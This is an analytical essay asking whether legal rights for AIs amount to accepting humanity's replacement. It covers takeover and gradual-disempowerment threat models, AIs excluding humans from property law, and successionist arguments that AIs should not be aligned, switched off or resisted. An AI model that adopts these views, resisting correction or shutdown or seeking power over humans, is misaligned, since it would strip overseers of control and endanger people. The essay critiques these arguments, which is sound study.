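# Does Legal Coexistence with Superintelligent AI Amount to Accepting Human Replacement?

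## What the charge says and what "replacement" can mean

Coexistence proposals would give artificial intelligence (AI) systems legal rights of their own and have them live with humans under shared law. Most would let an AI own property, sign contracts and go to court, and a few would eventually let it vote or hold office. The proposals concern future AIs that match humans at nearly all work, or superintelligent ones that surpass human thinking in every domain. The economists, lawyers and philosophers who propose them often argue that AIs with something to lose would have less reason to fight. Critics reply that such plans accept the replacement of humanity by AI, whatever their proponents say about peace and trade.

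Suppose that some decades from now AIs own firms. They win contracts because they are cheaper and better, invest what they earn, and eventually hold most of the world's wealth. They have paid for all of it, and no one has broken a law. Humans are alive, most of them richer than their grandparents, and they live on dividends, pensions and gifts. Human parliaments still meet, but AIs decide what gets built, where the energy goes and which research gets done. Have AIs replaced humanity?

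People who agree on every detail of this picture give different answers. In the comments on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a series of posts by an AI-safety researcher, the AI rights advocate Matthew Barnett says that "AI takeover" is ambiguous. The term suggests a violent revolution, but it also fits a world in which AIs get legal rights and win the job of running society "fair and square".

Much of the trouble lies in the words "coexistence", "handover" and "succession". Coexistence is a legal arrangement. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay in favour of AI rights, describes humans and AIs cooperating on the basis of clearly defined rights. A handover is a lasting transfer of control over the future from humans to AIs, whether or not humans survive it. Succession means that AIs come after humans, either as the beings that exist or as the beings that make the decisions, and successionism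 is the view that this would be good or that nobody should resist it. The world in the picture is a case of coexistence, but it also looks very much like a handover.

Humans could hand over authority to AI without anyone choosing that outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a "cession of authority" through small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, until humans are marginal in their own economy. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit contrasts this kind of drift with a handover that a wiser and better coordinated humanity might choose after reflection, which he does not rule out.

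### Legal personhood and the ladder of rights

The law does not currently allow AIs to own anything. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold none. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI systems are objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. An AI that trades shares today does so for someone else, who keeps the profit.

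To keep the profit itself, the AI would need legal personhood, which is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Something can have legal personhood without being alive. A haulage company, for example, can own lorries, borrow from a bank, sue a customer who does not pay and be sued by a cyclist whom one of its drivers has hit. Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons of this kind, which exist because the law creates them, from natural persons such as human beings, whom the law only recognises. Under international law and the laws of most states, recognition as a natural person brings the right to life, due process, freedom from slavery and freedom of speech. A company has no right to life, and a court can wind it up if it cannot pay its debts.

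The comparison between companies and AIs is limited because companies are aggregations of humans, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?*, and one can trace their decisions back to human agents and shareholders. An AI is an artefact whose actions may be opaque even to its makers. A rich company has human owners, but a rich AI with rights of its own might have none. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AIs legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

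Rights for AIs also come in steps, and a proposal can stop at any of them. The lowest step is protection against harm, such as a rule against shutting an AI down arbitrarily. Animal cruelty laws give animals this kind of protection without letting them own property. The next step is private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why an AI needs all three together. A contract is of little use to an AI if anyone may seize the proceeds, so it also needs property rights. If humans may destroy it at will, their offers resemble threats, so it needs the right to sue, and with that a right to due process in court. The highest step is political rights, which are the rights to vote, speak and assemble under legal protection, give money to campaigns and stand for office.

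Societies already separate these steps. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants without citizenship, though neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, and Salib and Goldstein think this is because a government that did so would lose the gains from dealing with them. They take no firm position on political rights for AIs, but they would withhold the rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, which humans have in some form. Barnett asks for more in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, arguing that protection from abuse alone would leave AIs safe but dependent, like children. In the long term, he wants sufficiently capable AIs to have the legal autonomy of adults.

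"Legal equals", meaning beings with the same civil, economic and political rights, describes only the top of this ladder, and most proposals would give AIs fewer rights. That is a fair reply to critics who worry about AIs outvoting humans. It is a weaker reply to those who worry about AIs owning most of the world, because private-law rights alone could allow that. Wealth can also give AIs some political influence without votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect economic power to influence policy and regulation, which can then generate more economic power.

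### Four outcomes under one word

Replacement can mean that humans die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Mass death could begin with legal acts as well as with war or plague. A commenter on Kulveit's post asks about AIs that buy up farmland and put it to other uses, so that large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. In the general case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks wealthy.

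Humans might instead survive as a small minority, either because their numbers fall or because AIs multiply while the human population stays the same. Copying an AI is about as easy as copying a file, and Salib and Goldstein warn that AIs with an unsupervised right to replicate could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. Being outnumbered would matter a great deal if AIs could also vote.

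A different outcome is an AI-owned economy in which humans survive and prosper but no longer make the decisions. Barnett calls this "peaceful disempowerment", in which humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority, but without violence, destitution or loss of rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same world with dismay and call it "relative disempowerment". Human labour's share of income tends towards zero, and people live on capital, redistribution or a basic income. The economy grows rapidly, but nearly all of its activity eventually serves the AIs' own operations, such as vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to humans.

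Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of a civilisation by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, which runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), though they do not claim to be able to measure agency. Their scheme shows why this outcome divides people, since survival and capacity are as high as ever but agency is near zero. Delegation alone would not reduce agency that far, because people often hand decisions to others and take them back when they are unhappy with the result. Permanent disempowerment, on the Sienickis' definition, requires that every realistic means of taking decisions back has gone for good. They add that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared, so parliaments that still meet would be weak evidence that people still have influence.

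Humans could also merge with AIs or become them. Barnett's essay mentions uploading minds to computers and upgrading cognition as one way for people to adapt to a world that AIs dominate. Would those people have survived? *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing extinction, concedes that even the meaning of "human survival" is open to debate, because it may become unclear what counts as a human being.

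*Models of Extinction*, a review of mathematical work on the fossil record, separates true extinction from pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears because its own fitter descendants have replaced it. Extinction statistics do not distinguish the two, because they are based on the date of the latest known specimen. A future census of *Homo sapiens* might have the same defect. If everyone uploaded, it would record an extinction, though the uploaded people might well disagree that humanity had ended. Whether humanity had survived would depend on which kind of continuity one cares about: that of a biological species, a culture or a self-governing community. Universal uploading would end the first but could leave the other two intact.

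### Four readings of "amounts to accepting"

The verb in the charge is as loose as the noun. To say that a proposal amounts to accepting replacement can mean any of these things:

1. Its advocates want replacement.
2. The proposal would foreseeably produce replacement, whatever its advocates want.
3. Its advocates would not mind replacement if it came.
4. Loss of collective human control, which the proposal permits, already is replacement.

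A single sentence can express more than one of these attitudes. Kulveit writes that, as far as he understands, at least one of the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, holds a philosophy that sees succession by arbitrary AIs as good and "the demise of humans as not a big deal". Calling succession good comes close to wanting it, whereas seeing the demise of humans as no big deal only means not minding it.

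The best evidence that an advocate wants AIs to replace humans would be the advocate's own statement that a future run by AIs is better than one run by humans, together with a preference for it even if humans could keep control without giving anything up. Some people say such things openly. Supporting AI property rights is not by itself evidence of wanting replacement, because a person may support them out of fear of what AIs without rights would do. The charge that advocates want replacement is false of anyone who sincerely hopes for a human future.

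If the charge is a forecast, the sincerity of those who favour coexistence does not rebut it. The relevant evidence is economic and legal: who would earn what, who would keep it, and which institutions would still answer to humans. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human needs largely because they depend on human labour and thought, and that once AI supplies both, they may drift away from what humans want. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that AIs might enforce property rights among themselves and exclude humans, much as human law protects animals only as far as humans choose.

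*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that accounts of this type assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans slowly lose power. A commenter on Barnett's essay doubts that AIs would ever become rich, because humans start out with all the wealth and AIs would probably earn no more than subsistence wages without help from the law or very strong social norms. If that is right, AIs would never come to own nearly everything.

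Even a sound forecast of replacement counts against a proposal only if the proposal makes replacement more likely. The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on AI rights, because competitive pressure can still lead firms to hand decisions to AIs they own as property. Salib and Goldstein go further, arguing that because AIs have no rights under current law, humans and AIs each have a reason to disempower or destroy the other first.

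We can judge whether an advocate minds replacement by what they would give up to prevent it, such as whether their proposal reserves anything to humans or includes a condition under which the AIs' rights lapse. An advocate may also be indifferent to some outcomes and not others. In the comments on Kulveit's post, Barnett says it would be bad if AIs' actions left a large fraction of humans destitute and dying, but he has far fewer objections to AIs gaining power gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. An accuser who doesn't name the outcome can make this weaker concern about losing control sound like indifference to mass death.

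Whether losing control already is replacement is a question about value, which neither forecasts nor confessions can settle. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe and an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life never falls below today's. Sienicki and Sienicki group it with extinction, but they admit that this involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Another commenter on Kulveit's post objects that most people are disempowered already. This is a good objection to the claim that each person would lose a large say in the future. It has less force against the claim that humans collectively would lose control, because the few who decide now are human and need other humans to get anything done.

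Answering one reading of the charge therefore does not answer the others. An advocate who proves that she hopes for a human future has not shown that her plan would lead to one. If economists showed that AIs would stay poor, the forecast of replacement would fail, but an advocate who would not have minded replacement would still be indifferent to it. An advocate who does not want replacement, would not cause it and is not indifferent to it must still say whether humans who prosper without being in control have been replaced.

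Arguments on both sides slip from one reading to another. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first claims that letting each entity pursue its own desires "predictably results in succession", then says that a closely related philosophy "advocates" successionism, and so treats a predicted result as an endorsement. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* contains a complaint that writers in the other camp defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then treat the forms likely to happen by default as good.

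## People who openly favour replacement by AI

A small number of technologists and philosophers say openly that AI should replace humanity. This is the strongest form of successionism, and critics believe that coexistence proposals amount to it whatever their advocates intend. As early as the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "the children of our minds". He expected them to take over from humans and, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, saw this as no reason for gloom.

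Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly took a similar position in a disagreement with Elon Musk in 2015. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought that humans should let digital minds take over, and he accused Musk of "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. This account is second-hand, and the accusation alone would not establish Page's conclusion. Rejecting speciesism means giving an AI's interests, if it has any, the same weight as similar human interests. That is a reason to share the world with AIs, but to justify handing it over, Page would have needed a further claim, such as that digital minds would live better lives than humans or make wiser decisions.

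### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create what he calls a worthy successor. According to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Under this definition, the successor would replace humans as decision-makers. Humans could survive, but the definition doesn't require the successor to keep them alive.

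Much of a successor's worth would lie in its capacity for experience. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, we should let it. But humans could pass consciousness on to AI and still exist themselves. To conclude that humans should stop deciding the future, or stop existing, Faggella would also have to show that they are an obstacle to what AI could achieve.

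Faggella put his case to an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, where he dismissed any attempt to keep humanity in its present form as silly. Successionists, as Vox describes their view, think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, as most AI companies try to do. That reasoning assumes an AI would acquire good values without anyone instilling them. If greater intelligence does not by itself make an AI more moral, an unaligned AI could be powerful and conscious and still be a terrible successor. Faggella's own definition, which requires wisdom as well as power, would rule it out.

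Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he told the symposium. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella had set that option aside in his invitation to an earlier symposium in San Francisco, writing that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that serves humanity as a tool for ever. Carson's option also differs from coexistence, because a tool cannot own property or sue anyone, so an AI with legal rights of its own would already be more than he wants.

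Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what should come next. Transhumanists wanted to preserve some version of humanity through life extension, enhanced minds and eventually uploading, whereas posthumanists wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with humans and then direct both its own evolution and ours, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

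These remarks are good evidence that such people exist, but not of how many there are. Vox calls the view highly influential and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but an employee's attendance doesn't show what the company wants. Press coverage can also blur the difference between wanting replacement and not minding it. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, uses the word "hoping" in its headline, but its opening claims only that some of these figures are "pretty okay with" humans being subjugated, replaced or wiped out.

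Somebody could want AI to succeed humanity and still favour slow, careful development. Wood and Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast, describe Faggella's three-by-three grid, which separates the future people want from how they would reach it. Effective accelerationism, a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, combines the wish for a successor with haste. Its followers want advanced AI as soon as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

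Faggella is more selective about successors than that. In *AI After Us* (2026), a conversation with Robert Wright, he discussed succession scenarios to avoid, which suggests he would not welcome just any AI. But he has little patience for the idea of humans staying in charge. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a tweet in which he dismisses "dumb apes forever" as an ending for life on Earth. Kulveit counts such disdain among the ideas that help successionism spread by making human replacement seem less tragic.

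### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in his field, starts from what he thinks will happen. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
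3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that succession by either AIs or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. The second possibility matters because augmented humans might count as a continuation of humanity. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the first and fourth are open to doubt. The first describes present conditions, which could change if, for instance, governments agreed to limit AI. According to the fourth, intelligence determines who gets power. Among humans, power also depends heavily on law, inheritance and strength of numbers, and clever people often work for less clever owners. A very wide gap in intelligence might overwhelm such arrangements, but Sutton asserts this without argument.

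Even if succession is inevitable, people need not welcome it and may try to delay it. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* compares the end of the species to the death of an individual, which most people try to put off although they know it will come. Sutton therefore needs a reason to think succession is good, and he looks for one in "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but one species is now designing minds that it can understand and alter, and that will design others in turn. Sutton calls this one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of it. But the sequence shows only that the universe has changed, and a later stage may be worse than an earlier one. The Vox reporter also rejects the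 idea that the universe has a point of view, arguing that value is always value to someone.

Sutton also appeals to kinship. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

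Patel drew a different lesson from the family comparison. Good parents try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm, even though they do not plan the child's career. He added that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. Calling AIs our offspring therefore does not excuse us from asking what they will be like. The comparison is also weak because children take over from parents who would have died anyway, whereas AIs could displace people who would otherwise have gone on living, along with their children.

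Sutton's recommendations are milder than his predictions. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people, and that in both we should seek decentralised cooperation instead of centralised control based on fear. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and warns against confining them to an inferior status. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary.

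An advocate of coexistence could agree with nearly all of this, but it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that we should not resist succession even though AIs might, in words that Truthdig quotes, "displace us from existence". If change has to be voluntary, people may refuse it, which is a kind of resistance. Sutton responds by doubting that humans had much control to lose. His interview with Faggella is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and he pointed out to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. Like the similar comment on Kulveit's post, this is true of most individuals but not of humans collectively.

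### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for extinction without appealing to the cosmos or to inevitability. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017, starts from an ordinary belief about what we owe to the future. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. We have a strong moral reason to leave those who come after us a much better world, if we can do so at fairly little cost.
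2. Before long, we will plausibly be able to make artificial creatures with any physical and mental traits we like.
3. Such creatures could have better lives than humans if the planet's resources went to them.
4. Ending our own species to make room for them would cost us little by comparison.

Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that other beings can exist in our place.

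The first premise resembles many people's view of climate change, that we should make some sacrifices now for people who are not yet born and can never do anything for us in return. Shiller extends this idea to future beings of any kind.

The second premise is stronger than it seems. If people could give artificial creatures whatever traits they chose, they would have solved the problem of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. They could then make creatures that enjoy living alongside humans, or that live well on very little, and humans would have less reason to make way. Without that control, people could not be confident that the creatures would live well. The argument is strongest in the narrow case where people can make the creatures happy but cannot make them willing to share.

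How much harm extinction would do depends on how it happened. Killing people would do far more harm than the argument allows for. A generation could instead have no children and live out their lives in comfort, with artificial creatures to do the work. But many people want children, and many care what becomes of their language, faith or country after they die. A government would have to force these people to comply or exempt them, and if it exempted them, humans would not go extinct. The Atlantic also counts the end of all our projects and values as part of extinction, and a comfortable last generation would still suffer that loss.

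Even if all four premises are true, the step from "successors would have better lives" to "we should make way for them" depends on what makes one population preferable to another. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans whose lives rate 7 out of 10, or ten billion artificial creatures whose lives rate 9. If we should choose the population with the larger total welfare, we should choose the creatures, whose total is 90 billion compared with 70 billion for the humans. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Not making the creatures would then harm no one, because they would never exist to miss anything, whereas extinction would thwart the aims of people who are already alive.

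Person-affecting views face what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large policy, such as changing how a country produces energy, affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive are different people from those who would have existed under another policy. If the policy causes pollution, it makes none of them worse off, because they would never have been born without that policy, yet polluting still seems wrong. So we appear to have reasons to make the future go well for whoever lives in it.

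Shiller needs a stronger principle, that we should also choose who lives in the future by how well they would live. People can accept the weaker principle and reject this one. For example, most people think a couple should give their child a good life, but few would tell the couple to stay childless so that a happier family could have the house.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) questions the related argument that we should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off than we are. Under that argument, the people who change could at least be the ones who benefit. In Shiller's version, humans make the sacrifice for the benefit of other beings.

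Replacement also requires that humans and their successors compete for the same resources. Shiller writes about one planet, but successionists often think about a much larger territory. The Atlantic reports a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a computer using all the matter and energy in the accessible universe could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations a second, against about 10¹⁷ for the fastest supercomputer of 2020. Nearly all of that matter and energy lies beyond the Earth. If AIs could use it while humans stayed on Earth, human extinction would add only a tiny fraction to the total. Someone who cared only about maximising welfare might still want that fraction, but anyone who gives existing people even a modest claim to stay would not.

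### Successors without experience

An AI could be highly intelligent and have no experiences, in which case nothing could go well or badly for it. If such AIs replaced humans, the planet would contain none of the welfare on which Shiller's argument depends. The same objection applies to Faggella's position, since an unconscious successor would put the flame out.

Successionists know that an AI might not be conscious. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has an episode with the philosopher of mind Susan Schneider called "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". His interview with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which makes consciousness a condition for stepping aside. The condition is sensible, but someone has to check whether an AI meets it. AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so an AI might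 describe joy or pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Scientists have no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious, and until they do, the condition gives humans a reason not to step aside.

Others reply that a mind is a pattern of information that could run on many kinds of hardware. The Atlantic attributes this idea to the author Ray Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", and to the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who writes about minds that do not depend on any particular material. If they are right, being made of silicon does not prevent an AI from having experiences. But the idea is a better argument for the consciousness of uploaded people than for that of other AIs. An upload would copy the pattern of a brain that we already believe to be conscious, while an AI built to win contracts or prove theorems might have a quite different pattern. The researcher at the New York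 symposium suggested that AIs have learned from human text, but that is not enough either, because a library also preserves human text and cannot enjoy the world in our place.

One could instead gamble that the successors are conscious. Let *p* be the probability that they are. Let *k* be the welfare they would get from a given quantity of resources if conscious, divided by the welfare humans get from it. Giving them the humans' share raises expected welfare only if *p* × *k* is greater than 1. In the example above, *k* is 9/7, so *p* would have to exceed 7/9, or about 78 per cent. If artificial minds could get a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources, any probability above one in a thousand would be enough.

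That result is a reason to distrust the gamble, because it depends almost entirely on a guess about *k*. There is also little need to hurry. Extinction is irreversible, whereas humans can wait for a better theory of consciousness while AIs develop alongside them. If the AIs turned out to have no experiences, there would still be conscious humans.

Supporters of replacement can also deny that consciousness matters. Sutton does not mention experience in his account of the universe's four stages, so an unconscious AI that designs other unconscious AIs could still belong to the last stage. This avoids the objection, but it means celebrating a future that nobody would experience.

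### Whether humans need to remain

Successionists and advocates of coexistence could support the same policies for years. Many in both camps object to keeping very capable AIs as mere tools, and Sutton's decentralised cooperation fits well with AIs owning property and making contracts. They disagree about a world in which AIs flourish and no humans are left. That world is Shiller's goal, and Faggella's definition allows it if the AIs are worthy. In a coexistence proposal, humans are parties to the arrangement and hold rights that AIs must respect, so that world would mean the proposal had failed.

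The word "successor" does not have to exclude humans. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith appeared on Faggella's podcast, the episode was titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, and humans could belong to such a civilisation.

A coexistence plan could protect people's lives and property without giving them a lasting say in what happens. Such a plan would rule out the future Shiller recommends, in which humans go extinct, but it would still permit the one in Faggella's definition, where something other than humanity determines the path of life. A critic could therefore be right to call it successionist in Faggella's sense.

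## Robin Hanson: shared law now, different descendants later

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, favours a form of legal coexistence and is also relaxed about AIs succeeding humans. In 2009 he argued that humans should care more about sharing a law with powerful robots than about sharing values with them. In 2023 he argued that AIs will be our descendants, and that we have little more reason to fear them than to fear our human descendants. He argues for the two positions separately, and the second raises a problem for the first.

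### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, begins with a question he asked his law and economics students about what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak, low-status robots that could be easily killed and had no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. Hanson thinks both the students and two dozen experts at a workshop shortly before missed the main point. The experts were happier with powerful robots, but most of them thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

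If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want people you already knew and liked, a market for your skills, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence. You would be unlikely to look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or to choose one by its answers to a survey of national values. Hanson applies the same test to immigrants and then to robots. He argues that we need not care much what they want if they get it by trading.

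Hanson gives shared values some weight. You might prefer neighbours who stay off your favourite hiking trail, because trails get crowded, and neighbours who share your taste in food, because local shops will then stock more of it. Immigrants who can vote could overturn the law that protects you, and very unhappy ones could revolt. Otherwise, he expects peace and productivity to matter more than shared values.

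Hanson's comparison with retirement applies to a later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people. With little to sell, people would live on what they own. Like someone choosing a country to retire in, they would need no employer, but would need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expects this "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place from which to watch what the robots do.

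Hanson is right about what retirees need, but they have protections that humans might lack. A pensioner who moves to Portugal has compared it with other countries and can leave if its laws change to her disadvantage. The locals expect to grow old too, which gives them a reason to treat old people well. Humans in an economy run by AIs might have nowhere else to go, and no AI would expect to become human. The AIs' tastes could also determine whether human retirees can afford to live, because Hanson's exception for crowded trails covers anything in short supply, including land and energy on Earth. He is counting on a vast, rich universe, which would help only if AIs looked elsewhere for resources or human investments kept pace with prices.

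Many people also have nothing to retire on. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson says almost everyone alive today owns neither AIs nor the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need. If AI suddenly took most jobs, these people would lose their wages, and most of them might starve without enough charity. He suggests insurance against such a sudden loss of jobs, paid out from a global portfolio of these assets. The law would protect what people already owned, but someone would have to buy the insurance before the jobs were lost.

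### Why powerful AIs might keep to the law

Hanson promises humans a long and prosperous retirement only if the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. Robbing humans would then damage a law the robots also need. Guive Assadi develops this idea in *The case for AI property rights*, which cites Hanson's post.

Hanson thinks something similar already protects retirees. Working adults could kill them all and take their property. He thinks that legal punishment and social disapproval restrain working adults more than kindness does, and that anyone planning such a seizure should fear becoming the victim of the next one. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that Hanson assumes too much, because these incentives may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power. The police who protect retirees today are human, and many have elderly parents.

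A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by pointing out that AIs need not act as one group. Similarly, clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have no common cause. This argument makes a joint attack on humans seem less likely, but it offers less reassurance about AIs that respect one another's property but not humans'.

A large advantage of law over values is that outsiders can check whether an AI is obeying it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson's post, concedes that shared values would be better in principle, since trading with the world economy is worth less than having a world economy devoted above all to pleasing you. But an AI's values are hard to verify, as are a company's. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly find out whether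 its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. The reply makes an exception for a single AI that soon controls everything, since no one could hold it to a law and its values would decide the outcome.

Hanson thinks that exception improbable because it requires several rare things at once. Technology must leap suddenly, the leap must improve abilities broadly, and a project must keep it secret for a long time. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two would probably occur together, since an AI able to improve itself could produce both. If so, the combination is less rare than it looks.

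Hanson would also free AIs that could resent being owned. Because such AIs are easy to copy, he expects competition to push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. Owning an AI would then be worth little more than hiring one, so its owner would lose little by freeing it, while keeping it enslaved could provoke a destructive revolt. Humans could still do well from their other assets.

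Low wages would not necessarily keep AIs poor. Hanson suggests that their share of wealth might grow because they could be more patient than humans, more productive or better protected from theft. They might also collect agency rents, the gains that managers make when owners cannot see what the managers are doing. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer have the main role in running civilisation. Hanson notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if AIs rise by the same rules that now determine which humans run things.

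### The argument from generational change

Hanson's reasons for being calm about such a future come mostly from his view of the human past. The argument combines *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from April 2023, with an essay he published that August:

1. Culture shapes human values deeply, and cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years.
2. Cultural change roughly keeps pace with technical and economic change, which will probably become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.
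3. Even without AI, then, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours.
4. People accept that each generation replaces the last and departs from its values.
5. AIs will be our descendants too.
6. A change of values therefore cannot by itself make succession by AIs worse than succession by humans.

The conclusion covers only changes in values. AIs might still be worse successors for other reasons, such as killing people or having no experiences.

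In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson defends the fifth step. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as love, laughter, music, law and democracy, and AIs that build further AIs will tend to pass these on. Hanson infers that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fearing them for their strangeness is an evolutionary mistake.

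Hanson compares this fear with a proposal to ban people from leaving Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. The proposal seems absurd because the people in space would be our own descendants. But he concedes that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their personal descendants to do badly in space. Most parents are in a similar position with AI, since they expect to have human grandchildren, who may be much worse suited than AIs to the future economy.

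Much also depends on what "descendant" means. If passing on culture is enough, a stranger who learns English and likes Mozart is partly a descendant of everyone who passed on the language and the music. That inheritance is real, but few people would disinherit their children in favor of that stranger. Natural selection doesn't determine what people should want either. People who use contraception act against it, and they aren't making a mistake.

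### How AIs differ from a new generation

When Hanson asked his Twitter followers, most said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because humans would still share more of our values. He complains that they could not explain much about why. One explanation is that children have human bodies, depend on adults for years and learn what hurts other people partly by being hurt themselves. Cultures vary widely, but parents have thousands of generations of evidence that children turn out recognisably human, and AI developers have no comparable evidence. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours.

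Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training an AI does not let us predict what it will want once it is far more powerful. In his 2025 review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson replies that humans are very pliable too, and that the argument would condemn any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed, including human ones. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one of the book's authors answered that good things survive when beings who value them deliberately make others who value them too. He compared this to an engine, which an engineer can improve by changing its design but random changes will wreck. Hanson asked whether such informed changes were any easier to make in humans than in AIs.

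That is a fair question, and it shifts the argument from kinship to control. If developers can give AIs broadly good values, kinship matters less, but then the future is safe because developers chose those values, which is different from accepting whatever values emerge. Hanson does give kinship some weight. He thinks that computer emulations of human brains might compete successfully with other AIs for a long time, and that this should reassure people who, like him, see emulations as far more human than other AIs.

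Critics raise speed as another difference. Hanson answers that human culture would also change fast without AI, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how fast the creatures that matter experience events. What looks like a sudden upheaval to us might feel like a long and orderly history to minds that think a thousand times faster. But people alive at the time would still experience it at human speed. If change came fifty times faster than it does today, an eighty-year life would contain 4,000 years of change at today's rate. People would have little chance to adapt or object, and their successors would arrive within their lifetimes.

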